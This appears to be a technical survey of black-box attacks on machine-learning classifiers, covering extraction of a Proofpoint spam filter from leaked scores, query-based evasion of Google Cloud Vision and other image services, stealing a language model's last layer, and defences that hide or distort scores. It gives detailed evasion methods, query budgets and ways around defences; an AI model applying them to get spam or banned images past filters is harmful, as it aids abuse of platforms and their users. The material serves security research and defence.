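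Pearce and Landers trained a network of their own design to imitate Proofpoint's scores, rather than solving for the filter's weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a copy that matches the original on all inputs and one that performs as well on a particular kind of data. Evasion can succeed with the second kind, or with a worse copy. If a copy of the hundred-feature filter has the right sign for 80 weights and the wrong sign for 20, an attacker who relies on it moves 80 features the useful way and 20 the wrong way. A shift of ε per feature then lowers the score by 6ε instead of 10ε. The item that scored 0.5 now needs a shift of just over 0.083 per feature, two thirds more than the shift of just over 0.05 needed with a perfect copy.

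Tramèr and colleagues had already described model extraction as a step towards evasion, and named spam filters among the models at risk. They did not test models based on bags of words, but thought attackers could easily work out those features too. Scores also let an attacker estimate the gradient without building a copy of the model.

### What a label gives away

The obvious precaution is to return only the verdict, which carries much less information than a precise score. Ten answers of "blocked" or "passed" can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, so finding one weight to about one part in a thousand takes about ten answers, where one precise score can be enough. Finding all 100 weights takes at least 1,000 answers.

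Practical attacks need more than this minimum. Tramèr and colleagues tested an older method by Lowd and Meek, which starts with one item that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The attacker submits the point halfway between them, keeps whichever half contains the change of verdict, and repeats. Ten rounds reduce the gap to about a thousandth. The score is zero where the verdict changes, so the attacker has an equation again. The attacker can never learn the overall size of the weights from labels, because doubling the weights and the bias would leave every verdict the same, but evasion does not depend on that size.

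The method took 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times the 41 that the same models had needed with scores, and 5,650 at most. At that rate, extracting the weights of the hundred-feature filter would take some 5,000 labelled emails instead of 101 scored ones. A more efficient method trains a copy, queries the target on the inputs where the copy is least certain, and retrains the copy on the results. It needed 827 queries on average for the copy to agree with the original on over 99 per cent of inputs. Withholding the score makes extraction slower and more conspicuous, but a few thousand messages is not many for a spammer.

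### Larger models

*Introducing emailbench*, from Proofpoint, reports that large language models are increasingly used to classify email. Equation counting does not scale to these models. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues found that exact extraction could recover only one layer of a model of this type.

A language model writes by scoring every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Its last layer computes the scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much smaller set of h internal numbers. An attacker who collects the full list of scores for many different prompts therefore finds that, after the first h lists, each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Counting the lists up to that point gives h, the width of the model. The attacker can also recover the last layer's weights from the same lists, except for an unknown mixing of the layer's h columns that no query of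 this type can undo.

Carlini and colleagues, with OpenAI's permission, recovered the last layer of two of its smaller models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that doing the same for one version of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $2,000, but did not carry out the full extraction. They saw no obvious way to recover more than the last layer, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing it.

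Access to scores also reduced the number of queries needed to attack OpenAI's interface. The interface returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Using both features, the best attack learned four token scores with each query. Without the probabilities, an attacker could still raise one token's score until it overtook another's and work out the difference between them, but the best attack of this type needed 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers told them of the attack.

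A spammer facing a filter built on a large language model is therefore unlikely to get an exact copy of the model. Pearce and Landers did not have an exact copy of Proofpoint's model either. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether stealing an exact copy is a greater threat than the approximate copying that ordinary access to a model already allows.

### Proofpoint's reply

Proofpoint disputed how much the attack could achieve. The scores came from MLX, an engine the company uses only to detect spam. Proofpoint said "mlxlogscore" was an interim score within MLX, which the product did not use directly to block messages. This weakens the claim that a good score gets a message delivered. It does less to undermine the method, because the headers contained several scores and the researchers had picked this one for its agreement with the others. An attacker who found that it predicted delivery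 poorly could train the copy on another score from the same headers.

Proofpoint also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. A new rule can catch a particular spam message, but updates make an attacker's copy of the model less accurate only if they change how the engine weighs words. Proofpoint did not say how often it retrained the model. Even changing all the weights every five minutes would not protect a small model. An attacker could copy the hundred-feature filter again after each change by sending 101 messages, about one every three seconds. A larger model would take longer to copy, so frequent updates could be a real obstacle to copying Proofpoint's engine if they changed the weights as well as the rules.

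Proofpoint's most substantial point concerned a second engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service, which it said the vast majority of its customers used alongside MLX. It said this engine updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. If every recipient has a different set of weights, scores for messages to one address, including an invented one, give no equations for another recipient's weights. This limits the attack for customers who have the engine, but how much depends on how far the recipients' models differ, which Proofpoint did not state. If the models share most of their weights, a copy of one may still serve as a surrogate for the rest.

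The company added that it did not use MLX to detect viruses or malware, and that Targeted Attack Protection, a separate product, was unaffected. This limits the harm an email can do if it gets past MLX, because an infected attachment still has to pass other checks. Those checks offer less protection against a fraudulent message that contains only text.

Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, or low. The CVE entry gives the same figure, while *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, also lists 4.3, or medium, under an older version of the scoring system. The 3.7 reflects an attack that is difficult to carry out and has a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. It covers the leak of the filter's scores but not any malicious email that gets through as a result. Proofpoint also recorded in its rating that working attack code exists,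 and classed the available remedy as a temporary fix.

### Who needs to see a score

Proofpoint recommended that customers turn on Recipient Verification, which stops mail to invalid addresses before it reaches the organisation's own server. That server then has no such mail to bounce, so outsiders lose the easiest way to read the headers. Anyone who can open a message inside the organisation can still read them, including a dishonest employee or an intruder who has taken over a mailbox. The measure also works only if the customer has set it up properly.

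The other measure, which Proofpoint called optional, was to stop adding the header. This is the stronger of the two because it removes the scores from every message, whoever receives it. It also seems to have little downside, since Proofpoint said that customers mostly used the header to see scoring results in downstream systems and that removing it did not affect how well the product worked. This is a good reason to leave the header off unless a customer asks for it.

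Administrators need the score to adjust the filter or investigate a missing message, but senders never do. A header travels wherever the message goes, so the filter could instead record the score in a log that only administrators can open, which would serve them as well. It could also remove the header from any mail that leaves the organisation. Companies that sell access to language models have a harder choice, since their customers pay for the answers and some have legitimate uses for the probabilities. Carlini and colleagues suggested letting users either see the probabilities or adjust the token scores, but not both in one query. Providers can also alter the scores they return.

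A sender may still learn the verdict without the header. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, says the filter produces an error that labels a message as spam when its score is too low. If that error reaches the sender, the slower label-only attacks remain possible. Neither measure affects the data Pearce and Landers had already collected. They included the scored datasets with their code, so others could train a copy of the filter without sending any email, and that copy would remain useful until Proofpoint changed how the filter weighs words.

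## Google's image-labelling service, 2018: attack by repeated queries

Pearce and Landers used a filter's scores to train a copy, then searched the copy for weak points. An attacker can also search the real model directly, sending it one altered input after another and keeping the changes that move its answer in the desired direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this to Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels customers' images. They altered a photograph of skiers until the service's first label for it was "dog", with a score of 91 per cent, although a person would still see skiers.

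Outsiders knew little about the model. Google had not published a list of the model's thousands of labels. Each answer contained at most ten labels, with confidence scores that did not seem to be probabilities.

### Three kinds of limited access

Earlier black-box attacks generally assumed that the attacker could send as many inputs as necessary and read the probability of every class. Ilyas and colleagues defined three tighter settings:

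- In the query-limited setting the attacker sees every probability but can afford only so many queries. Clarifai, a company that sold a detector of indecent images, charged $2.40 or more per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500.
- In the partial-information setting the attacker sees scores for the top few classes only, perhaps for just one. Google Cloud Vision worked like this.
- In the label-only setting the attacker sees the top labels in order, perhaps only the first, and no scores. Photo-tagging apps such as Google Photos were the example.

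They also chose a targeted attack, which has to produce a particular wrong label, such as "dog". This is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. The distinction matters mainly for models with many classes, because a model with only two, such as a spam filter, has just one wrong label to aim for.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

The obvious way to find a gradient by queries is to change one input value slightly at a time and measure how the score changes. The images in the main experiment had 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values. At two queries per value, a single gradient would take 536,406 queries, and the attacker needs a new gradient after every step.

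Ilyas and colleagues nudged all the values at once, at random. They drew a random pattern u, with one number for each input value, added a faint copy of it to the image and sent the result. Then they subtracted the same pattern and sent that. If the wanted class scored higher with the pattern added than with it subtracted, the pattern pointed at least partly in a useful direction. The estimate averages many patterns, each multiplied by the difference it made:

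gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

Here x is the image, P is the probability of the wanted class, n is the number of patterns and σ is the strength of the nudge, 0.001 for pixel values from 0 to 1. The team used 50 nudged images for each estimate, then took a step of projected gradient descent, the white-box method from the first section, with the estimate in place of the true gradient.

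Fifty queries give a very poor estimate, but a poor estimate is enough when the input is large. On the hundred-feature filter, using the 50 queries to test 25 random patterns would give the right sign for about 69 weights and the wrong sign for 31, a surplus of 38. Testing one feature at a time would do better, because it would find 49 signs for certain. If the filter instead had 268,203 features with weights of equal size, testing one at a time would still find only 49 signs. The random patterns would get each sign right only about 50.4 per cent of the time, but the right signs would outnumber the wrong ones by about 2,000. Shifting every feature by ε would then move the score as far as shifting 2,000 features whose signs were known.

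The team tested the three settings on their own network, Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They let each value change by up to 0.05 and picked the target classes at random, using 1,000 images in the first two settings and 100 in the third. The last column of the table gives the cost of the median number of queries at Clarifai's 2018 price.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Fee at $2.40 per 1,000 |
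|---|---|---|---|
| Every probability | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

The label-only figure is so high because the team had to construct a substitute score. They added random noise to the image 50 times and counted how often the classifier still returned the wanted label, reasoning that an image far inside a class tolerates more noise than one near its edge. Each score therefore took 50 queries, and each gradient estimate needed many scores.

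### From a dog to the skiers

The team used the partial-information attack on Google's service. The service did not return "dog" as a label for the skiing photograph, so there was no dog score to raise. The attack therefore starts with a photograph of a dog. It moves the picture as close to the skiing photograph as it can while keeping "dog" among the returned labels, then uses the gradient estimate to raise the dog score. It repeats these two steps until the picture is within the budget of the skiing photograph and "dog" is the first label.

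The perturbation budget was 0.1, twice that of the laboratory tests. The service also returned "snow" at 84 per cent and "ice" at 65, so it still labelled the scenery correctly. Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated the attack on this one photograph and gave no query count or success rate for Google's service. The demonstration shows that a targeted attack on a large commercial model was possible without knowing its design, but the figures in the table come from tests on the team's own network.

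Querying had a clear advantage over attacking a surrogate when the attack was targeted. An earlier team built examples on several surrogate models without querying Clarifai's service, and only 18 per cent of the targeted ones transferred to it.

### Random search

An attacker who sees scores can do without gradients altogether. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, replaced the estimate with trial and error. The attack keeps a current best version of the altered image and repeats the following steps:

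1. Choose a square patch at a random position and change its colours, keeping the alteration at the edge of the budget.
2. Send the result and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.
3. Keep the change if the margin fell, and otherwise discard it.
4. As the attack proceeds, make the squares smaller according to a fixed schedule.

The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives the formula for the margin, and *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes the shrinking squares.

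The attack only tries shifts at the edge of the budget because the best shift for every feature is either +ε or −ε, as the hundred-feature filter shows. The squares suit image networks, which process a picture in small patches, and neighbouring pixels often push the output the same way. On ImageNet models, Square Attack needed between a third and just over half of the queries used by the best earlier attack of its kind. Gradient masking does not hinder it, because it never uses a gradient.

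### Why labels can be enough

Even if the owner of the hundred-feature filter hides the scores, an attacker can find the sign of every weight with about 110 queries. Suppose the filter blocks an item that scores 0.5 and passes one that scores −0.5. Ten rounds of bisection between them, the halving search that Lowd and Meek used, find an item that still passes and has a score between −0.001 and 0.

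From that point the attacker raises the first feature by 0.02. If its weight is +0.1, the score rises by 0.002, which is enough to cross zero, and the filter blocks the item. If the weight is −0.1, the score falls and the item passes. This query reveals the sign of the first weight, and 99 more reveal the signs of the others. The attacker then returns to the malicious item and shifts every feature by just over 0.05 against the sign of its weight, and the item passes. The attacker doesn't need the exact weights, which would take some 5,000 labels to recover.

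Label-only attacks on image models follow the same plan. The first, the Boundary Attack by Brendel and colleagues, starts with a picture that the model labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of something else. It tries random steps near the boundary between the two classes and keeps those that bring the picture closer to the original without restoring the original's label. It needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

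HopSkipJump, published in 2020, chooses its steps better. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, break each round into three parts. The attack first bisects between the original and the misclassified picture to reach the boundary. It then adds random nudges r₁ to rₙ to the boundary point and records zᵢ = +1 if the model gets the nudged picture wrong and −1 if it gets it right. The average

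direction = (1/n) × Σ zᵢrᵢ

points away from the correct class. Finally, the attack takes a large step in that direction, halves the step until the picture is still misclassified, and begins the next round from there. The formula resembles the one for scores, with a vote of plus or minus one instead of a measured difference.

RayS, another 2020 attack, is closer to what the attacker did to the filter. It considers only changes in which every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down. It flips the direction of one block of pixels at a time and keeps the flip if a smaller change is then enough to reach the decision boundary.

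### Why a deep network costs more

An attacker can learn the filter's signs in 110 queries because the filter has only 100 features and the signs are the same everywhere. An image has a hundred thousand values or more, and in a deep network the effect of each depends on all the others. The decision boundary is curved, so a direction that works at one point fails a little further on, and the attacker has to estimate it again. Ilyas and colleagues reported a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 estimates at 50 queries each.

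Real services accept images in which each colour value is one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the full range, or about 0.004. Many laboratory attacks search for the decision boundary by bisecting in far finer steps. An attacker limited to the coarser steps never gets close enough to the boundary for a small change to alter the verdict. Debenedetti and colleagues suspected that this was why the commercial detector they attacked was much harder to evade than their own models.

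Attackers need fewer queries if they start with a good guess about which changes to an image will fool the model. Square Attack and RayS change neighbouring pixels in blocks, on the assumption that those pixels affect the model's output in similar ways. A surrogate model's gradients often resemble the target's, so they provide a better guess.

### Twenty queries on live services

By 2022, one team had reduced the number of queries needed to attack Google Cloud Vision to a few per image. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports a test on 100 ImageNet photographs that the service had labelled correctly. Using 20 surrogate models and a perturbation budget of about 0.047, the attack changed the first label in 91 per cent of cases, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. Any different first label counted as success, even one close in meaning to the original.

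*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which needs neither surrogate models nor scores. Most of its advantage comes from its starting point. Earlier label-only attacks began with random noise, an unrelated picture or the same change to every pixel. DPAttack builds its starting point from the original image, without any queries. It divides the image into small blocks and measures how strongly each spatial frequency, from broad shading to fine detail, varies from block to block. It then draws noise with the same mixture of frequencies and keeps only the noise's sign at each pixel.

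The reasoning behind this starting point is that networks tend to be most sensitive at the frequencies where ordinary images vary most. The correlation between the two was above 0.8 in every colour channel for one modern network, but for ResNet-50, a standard image network, it was only 0.03 in the brightness channel, which affects the output most. The starting point still worked well on ResNet-50. The median distance from the original image to the boundary was 0.069 in the chosen direction, compared with more than 0.3 for random noise.

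The noise forms runs of neighbouring values with the same sign. DPAttack treats each run as a unit, which reduces about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 runs. It flips the signs of large groups of runs first and smaller groups later, compares the flipped versions in pairs, and keeps whichever reaches the boundary at the shorter distance. It stops when that distance is within the budget.

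The team tested the attack on four commercial labelling services and compared it with ADBA, the strongest earlier method in their tests. The table gives results for a budget of 0.05. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Service | ADBA: success, average queries | DPAttack: success, average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83%, 105 | 100%, 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53%, 28 | 100%, 19 |
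| Tencent | 33%, 26 | 75%, 20 |
| Baidu | 65%, 26 | 90%, 20 |

With a budget of 0.1, DPAttack succeeded on at least 97 per cent of images on every service, with an average of 16 queries. At Clarifai's old price, 20 queries would cost about five cents.

These figures overstate how much easier the attack has become since 2018. DPAttack was untargeted, so it only had to change the top label, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had to make the service label the image as a dog. An untargeted attack is enough to get an indecent picture past a detector. Making a service report a particular object is still harder, and Liu and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

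### What people and cheap checks notice

A budget of 0.05 does not guarantee that a change is invisible. For *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues asked 127 people to rate original photographs and ones altered within that budget from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very visibly altered). They used four attacks that rely on scores: *Square Attack*, two versions of SimBA, which changes one element of the image at a time, and their own ECLIPSE, which smooths its estimated gradients. They ran the attacks against their own network, which stood in for a remote service, to make it label cats as dogs.

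| Attack | Rated 0 or 1 | Survived JPEG compression | Automatic detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, changing frequencies | 82% | 1% | 0.73 |
| ECLIPSE | 63% | 19% | 0.50 |
| SimBA, changing pixels | 27% | 2% | 0.63 |
| Square Attack | 9% | 15% | 0.96 |

Most participants were probably students under 30. Those who had never heard of adversarial examples rated even untouched photographs as more altered than the other participants did, but both groups ranked the attacks in the same order.

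JPEG compression, which many websites apply to every upload without intending it as a defence, undid most of the attacks. An altered image counted as surviving if it lost less than 0.05 of its confidence. Panebianco and colleagues prefer a looser limit of 0.3, under which 89 per cent of ECLIPSE's images survived, and their conclusion presents that figure as the share of attacks that still succeeded. But ECLIPSE stops as soon as the confidence passes 0.5, so an image that then loses 0.2 may no longer fool the model. An attacker could avoid the problem by compressing each image before sending it, so that the search keeps only changes that survive compression.

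The attacks that used fewer queries left the clearest traces. ECLIPSE, the hardest to detect automatically, took a median of 8,125 queries, while Square Attack used fewer but failed on 13 of 150 images. Liu and colleagues ran no such survey for DPAttack, but they report that its changes look much like those of RayS and ADBA and only slightly worse than those of other attacks.

How much it matters that changes to an image are visible depends on who is looking. A person checking identity documents may reject a blotchy photograph, but someone posting a banned picture only needs people to be able to see what it shows. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of indecent images, half the changes were larger than 32/255, or about 0.125. These changes were noticeable, but the content of the pictures was still clear.

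### Queries that get flagged

Counting queries treats them all as equally expensive. This fits a labelling service, which charges the same for every picture, but not a social network, which may suspend an account that uploads banned material. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a different measure:

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, and c₀ is the small cost of each. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the model classifies as bad, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each. They ran the standard label-only attacks on ResNet-50 and treated the class the attacker wanted to escape as bad. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) estimate in *Rewriting the Budget* that the social network X suspends an account after about five to ten violations. The last column of the table assumes ten.

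| Attack and measure of change | Median queries | Flagged | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack (ℓ2) | 4,555 | 3,843 | 385 |
| HopSkipJump (ℓ2) | 1,752 | 953 | 96 |
| HopSkipJump (ℓ∞) | 3,591 | 1,789 | 179 |
| RayS (ℓ∞) | 328 | 244 | 25 |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case, because an attack that explores a boundary keeps landing on both sides of it. An attacker can avoid some of these flags by making more queries. When the attacker of the hundred-feature filter bisects towards the boundary, the filter blocks about five of the ten queries. Walking from the passing item towards the blocked one in steps of a thousandth takes about 500 queries on average, but the filter blocks only the last. A compromise is to divide the distance into about 32 large steps, walk until the filter blocks a query, go back one step, and cover that step again in 32 small ones.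 This takes about 32 queries on average, two of them blocked. Bisection is best if a blocked query is less than about seven times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary one. The compromise is best from there up to a ratio of about 470, and the slow walk is best above that.

Finding the signs afterwards is harder to disguise. If half the weights are positive, 50 of the 100 nudges get blocked, and the attacker cannot avoid them without already knowing the signs. HopSkipJump uses more than 90 per cent of its queries for such nudges. A modified version, which replaces most nudges with slow walks, cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 while multiplying unflagged queries by 350 to 1,400. Modifying RayS worked better. The new version needed 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as before, and two to three times as many unflagged ones. On the commercial detector, with 200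 images, it needed 79 flagged queries against 172 for ordinary RayS.

Salmani and colleagues object that unflagged queries also use up an attacker's resources. X allows 2,400 posts a day from one account. An attack that sends a million unflagged posts for every hundred flagged ones would lose ten accounts to violations and use up the daily allowance of about 400 accounts. Their method takes as given how many unflagged queries one flagged query counts for. When it searches along a line, it splits the interval near the safe end, and closer to that end the more a flagged query counts. When it estimates a direction, it nudges from a point slightly inside the safe region, so that fewer nudges get flagged, and gives more weight to those that do. In some settings this improved on earlier attacks by up to 40 per cent.

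### Rate limits, fees and account checks

Limits on the number of queries stop the attacks of 2018 better than those of 2026. Under X's limit of 2,400 posts a day, a single account would need five days for the 11,550 queries of the query-limited attack and about three years for the 2.7 million of the label-only one. An attack of twenty queries fits within any ordinary user's allowance. Nor could a service raise its fees enough to deter a five-cent attack without losing its customers. Liu and colleagues used ordinary registered accounts, paid the normal fees and deliberately kept their request rate low. They concede that such tests may breach the services' terms.

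Penalties for flagged queries are a stronger measure, because they fall on attackers and mostly spare honest users. If the commercial detector guarded a platform with X's rules, an attacker using even the improved RayS would lose eight accounts for each picture that got past it. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender, who can then block the sender or have a person investigate. The cost to the attacker depends on the price of a new account. Attackers can buy accounts in bulk, so a platform gains more from making accounts hard to obtain than from lowering the number of violations it tolerates. An attack of 20 queries may not trigger the penalty at all, though if half of them were flagged, the attacker would lose one account.

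Delaying answers hinders an attacker more than charging a high price for them, because each step of these attacks depends on the answers to the one before. Someone attacking the hundred-feature filter must wait for ten rounds of bisection but can then send all 100 nudges together, so if every verdict took a day, the attack would last 11 days. The 230 rounds of the query-limited attack would take most of a year, and even DPAttack could need a few weeks. Facebook's spam detection already delayed its response for a similar reason. A platform that removes posts can delay its answers more easily than a labelling service whose customers want an answer in a second, but the banned post stays visible in the meantime.

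All these limits count queries without comparing them, but a service can also look for runs of similar queries, as the detector Blacklight does. None of this helps if the attacker can practise on the same model elsewhere. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a detector of indecent images that was sold as a service. It charged the same for flagged pictures as for others, because customers are expected to send it indecent pictures. If a platform moderates its own users with a model that it also sells in this way, an attacker can use the paid service to find a picture that evades the model, then upload only that picture to the platform.

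## Defences that hide or distort the scores

Fees, rate limits and account checks restrict how many queries an attacker can send. Score-based attacks compare the confidence scores of slightly different inputs, so a service can also withhold the scores, make them less precise or make them misleading, while still returning the right label. Most of these methods need no retraining and reduce accuracy little or not at all.

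### Returning less

The simplest defence is to return only the label. This stops every score-based attack, but the attacker can switch to a label-only one. Having to switch was a severe handicap in 2018, but DPAttack has made it a slight one for untargeted attacks. Returning only the label also prevents honest users from seeing how sure the model is.

Panebianco and colleagues note that many image services return scores for only the top few classes. This does little against an untargeted attack, because the attacker needs only the margin between the top two classes, and both are on the list. If a model has only two classes, one probability is enough, since the two add up to 100 per cent. The restriction hinders a targeted attack more, because the class the attacker wants may be missing from the list. The attacker can get round this by starting from a picture of that class, as Ilyas and colleagues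 did with the dog.

Rounding hides the small differences that an attacker measures. If the hundred-feature filter rounds its score to the nearest 0.1, raising one feature by 0.02 moves the true score by 0.002, and the rounded score usually stays the same. But the attacker can bisect between a blocked item and a passing one, and ten rounds find an item just above the point where the rounded score changes from 0.5 to 0.4. Raising a feature of that item by 0.02 then either changes the rounded score or does not, which reveals the sign of that feature's weight. The attack takes 110 queries, compared with 101 for exact scores.

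Rounding the scores probably makes an attack on a deep network take more queries, because each step requires a new search for a point where the rounded score changes. It should hinder gradient estimation, which relies on tiny changes to the input, more than random search, which takes larger steps.

### Random noise and averaging

Another defence adds randomness, so that the same input gets a slightly different score each time. The owner can add noise to the input, to the numbers inside the network, or to the output.

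Suppose the filter's owner adds noise of about 0.05 to every score. To find the sign of one weight, the attacker raises the feature by 0.1, lowers it by 0.1 and compares the two scores. The true difference is 0.02, but the noise in the comparison is about 0.07, so the attacker gets the sign right only 61 per cent of the time. Averaging k scores for each input divides the noise by √k. With 100 scores for each of the two inputs, the noise falls to 0.007 and the attacker is right 99.8 per cent of the time. Doing this for all 100 features takes 20,000 queries.

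The attacker could get the same accuracy from 200 queries by moving each feature ten times as far, because the filter's weights are the same everywhere. In a deep network the slope varies from point to point, so a long step would estimate the slope at the starting point less accurately, and averaging matters more.

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, measured the effect of averaging on several random defences. They also proposed one of their own, which works on logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. It multiplies all the logits by one random positive number m, drawn afresh for each query:

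z′ = m × z

The order of the classes stays the same, so the label never changes, but the margin jumps up and down from query to query.

The tests used ResNet-18, an image network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker ran up to 1,000 steps of Square Attack with a budget of 0.05, and used either one answer or the average of ten at each step. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is 80 per cent. The undefended model had a calibration error of 2.7 points.

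| Defence | Attack success, one answer | Attack success, ten answers | Accuracy lost (points) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker input noise | 57% | 83% | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Stronger input noise | 57% | 74% | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Noise inside the network | 59% | 72% | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Output noise | 57% | 70% | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 40% | 55% | 0 | 4.0 |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36% | 43% | 0 | 4.5 |

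Averaging repeated answers helped the attacker against every defence, but least against the widest random scaling. Dashtbani and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough answers could remove the randomness altogether.

An attacker may be able to overcome random scaling with fewer queries than averaging needs. If a model returns logits of 6, 4 and 1, multiplying them by m = 2 gives 12, 8 and 2. The margin between the top two classes doubles from 2 to 4, but the margin divided by the gap between the first and third classes stays at 0.4. This ratio does not depend on m, and it reaches zero exactly when the top two classes tie. An attacker who sees precise scores for three classes can therefore lower the ratio instead of the margin, with one query per step. Averaging tests do not measure how well the defence resists this attack.

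### Misleading the attacker's search

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defence, AAA, for services whose users and attackers see the same output. AAA keeps the confidence score roughly right for users but reverses its small rises and falls, which attackers rely on to judge whether their last change to the input helped.

One defence divides the possible scores into intervals of length τ (tau) and reverses the scores within each interval. Let τ be 0.6 in the hundred-feature filter. A true score between 0 and 0.6 is then shown as 0.6 minus that score, so the malicious item at 0.5 appears as 0.1. If the attacker shifts every feature by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the true score, it falls to 0.3 but the visible score rises to 0.3, so the attacker undoes the change. Shifting the features the other way lowers the visible score until the true score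 reaches the top of the interval, where the visible score jumps. The verdict never changes, because a positive score stays positive.

The same step can also correct the model's confidence. The defence searches for logits z that minimise

|margin(z) − misleading margin| + β × |confidence(z) − calibrated confidence|

where β sets how much weight calibration receives. With many classes there is room to satisfy both terms, since the runner-up's share of the probability can change while the top class keeps its own. A two-class filter has no such room, because the margin fixes the probability. Showing 0.1 in place of 0.5 turns 62 per cent confidence into 52.

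On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 (about 0.03), 2,500 queries of Square Attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 95 per cent to almost zero. With AAA, the network kept 81 per cent. An adversarially trained network kept 67 per cent and had also lost almost eight points of accuracy on ordinary pictures. AAA reduced calibration error from 3.5 to 2.5 points and added about 0.15 milliseconds of processing per picture.

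An attacker who suspects the trick can look for changes that raise the visible margin. In a test of 100 queries, this cut the defended model's accuracy from 81 to 57 per cent. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a smoother version, based on a sine wave, that reverses the slope in only part of each interval. It kept accuracy at 76 per cent against the same tactic. They also argued that real attackers do not know which defence they face, and would need many queries and much effort to find out.

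The sine version failed against an attacker who switches direction. The Pendulum attack, by Dashtbani and colleagues, lowers the visible margin until ten attempts in a row bring no progress, then raises it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. It increased the success rate of Square Attack against the sine version from 46 to 81 per cent. The successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115, so the defence still forced the attacker to make about 25 times as many queries.

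### The Dashed Line Defense

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, broke the sine version with nearly the same tactic. They concluded that an attacker can follow the visible margin wherever it slopes smoothly, up or down. Their defence breaks the slope into short pieces that alternate between two lines.

For a true margin L, let b = τ × ⌊L/τ⌋ be the start of its interval, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. The defence then shows one of two values:

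upper = b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

lower = b + hτ − h(L − b)

The number h, between 0 and 1, sets the height at which the two lines meet. Each interval consists of narrow slices that alternate between the upper and lower lines. Fu and colleagues used τ = 6, h = 0.3 and slices 2 per cent of an interval wide, which gives values such as these:

| True margin | Line | Visible margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | upper | 3.90 |
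| 2.85 | lower | 0.95 |
| 2.60 | lower | 1.02 |
| 2.50 | upper | 3.55 |

An attacker who lowers the true margin from 3.00 to 2.85 sees the visible margin fall from 3.90 to 0.95 and keeps the change. This is real progress, but each further improvement now looks worse because it raises the visible margin, whether to 1.02 or to 3.55. The attacker can escape only with a single step that takes the true margin below zero. Searching for higher visible margins also fails, because once the attacker accepts 3.55 in place of 1.02, every smaller true margin in the interval appears as a lower number.

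Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each network had classified correctly. The attacker had 2,500 queries of Square Attack and a budget of 0.05. They also tried three adapted versions of the attack, of which simulated annealing worked best. It accepts some steps that look worse, more often at first than later. The table gives attack success rates.

| Network | No defence, ordinary attack | Dashed Line, ordinary attack | Dashed Line, annealing | No defence, annealing | AAA (sine), strongest attack tried |
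|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 98% | 28% | 39% | 42% | 63% |
| RegNet-Y | 97% | 24% | 34% | 39% | 59% |
| MaxViT-T | 85% | 9% | 19% | 22% | 44% |

The labels did not change, so accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed the same. Fu and colleagues do not report calibration error, but they show that the visible margin never differs from the true one by more than τ.

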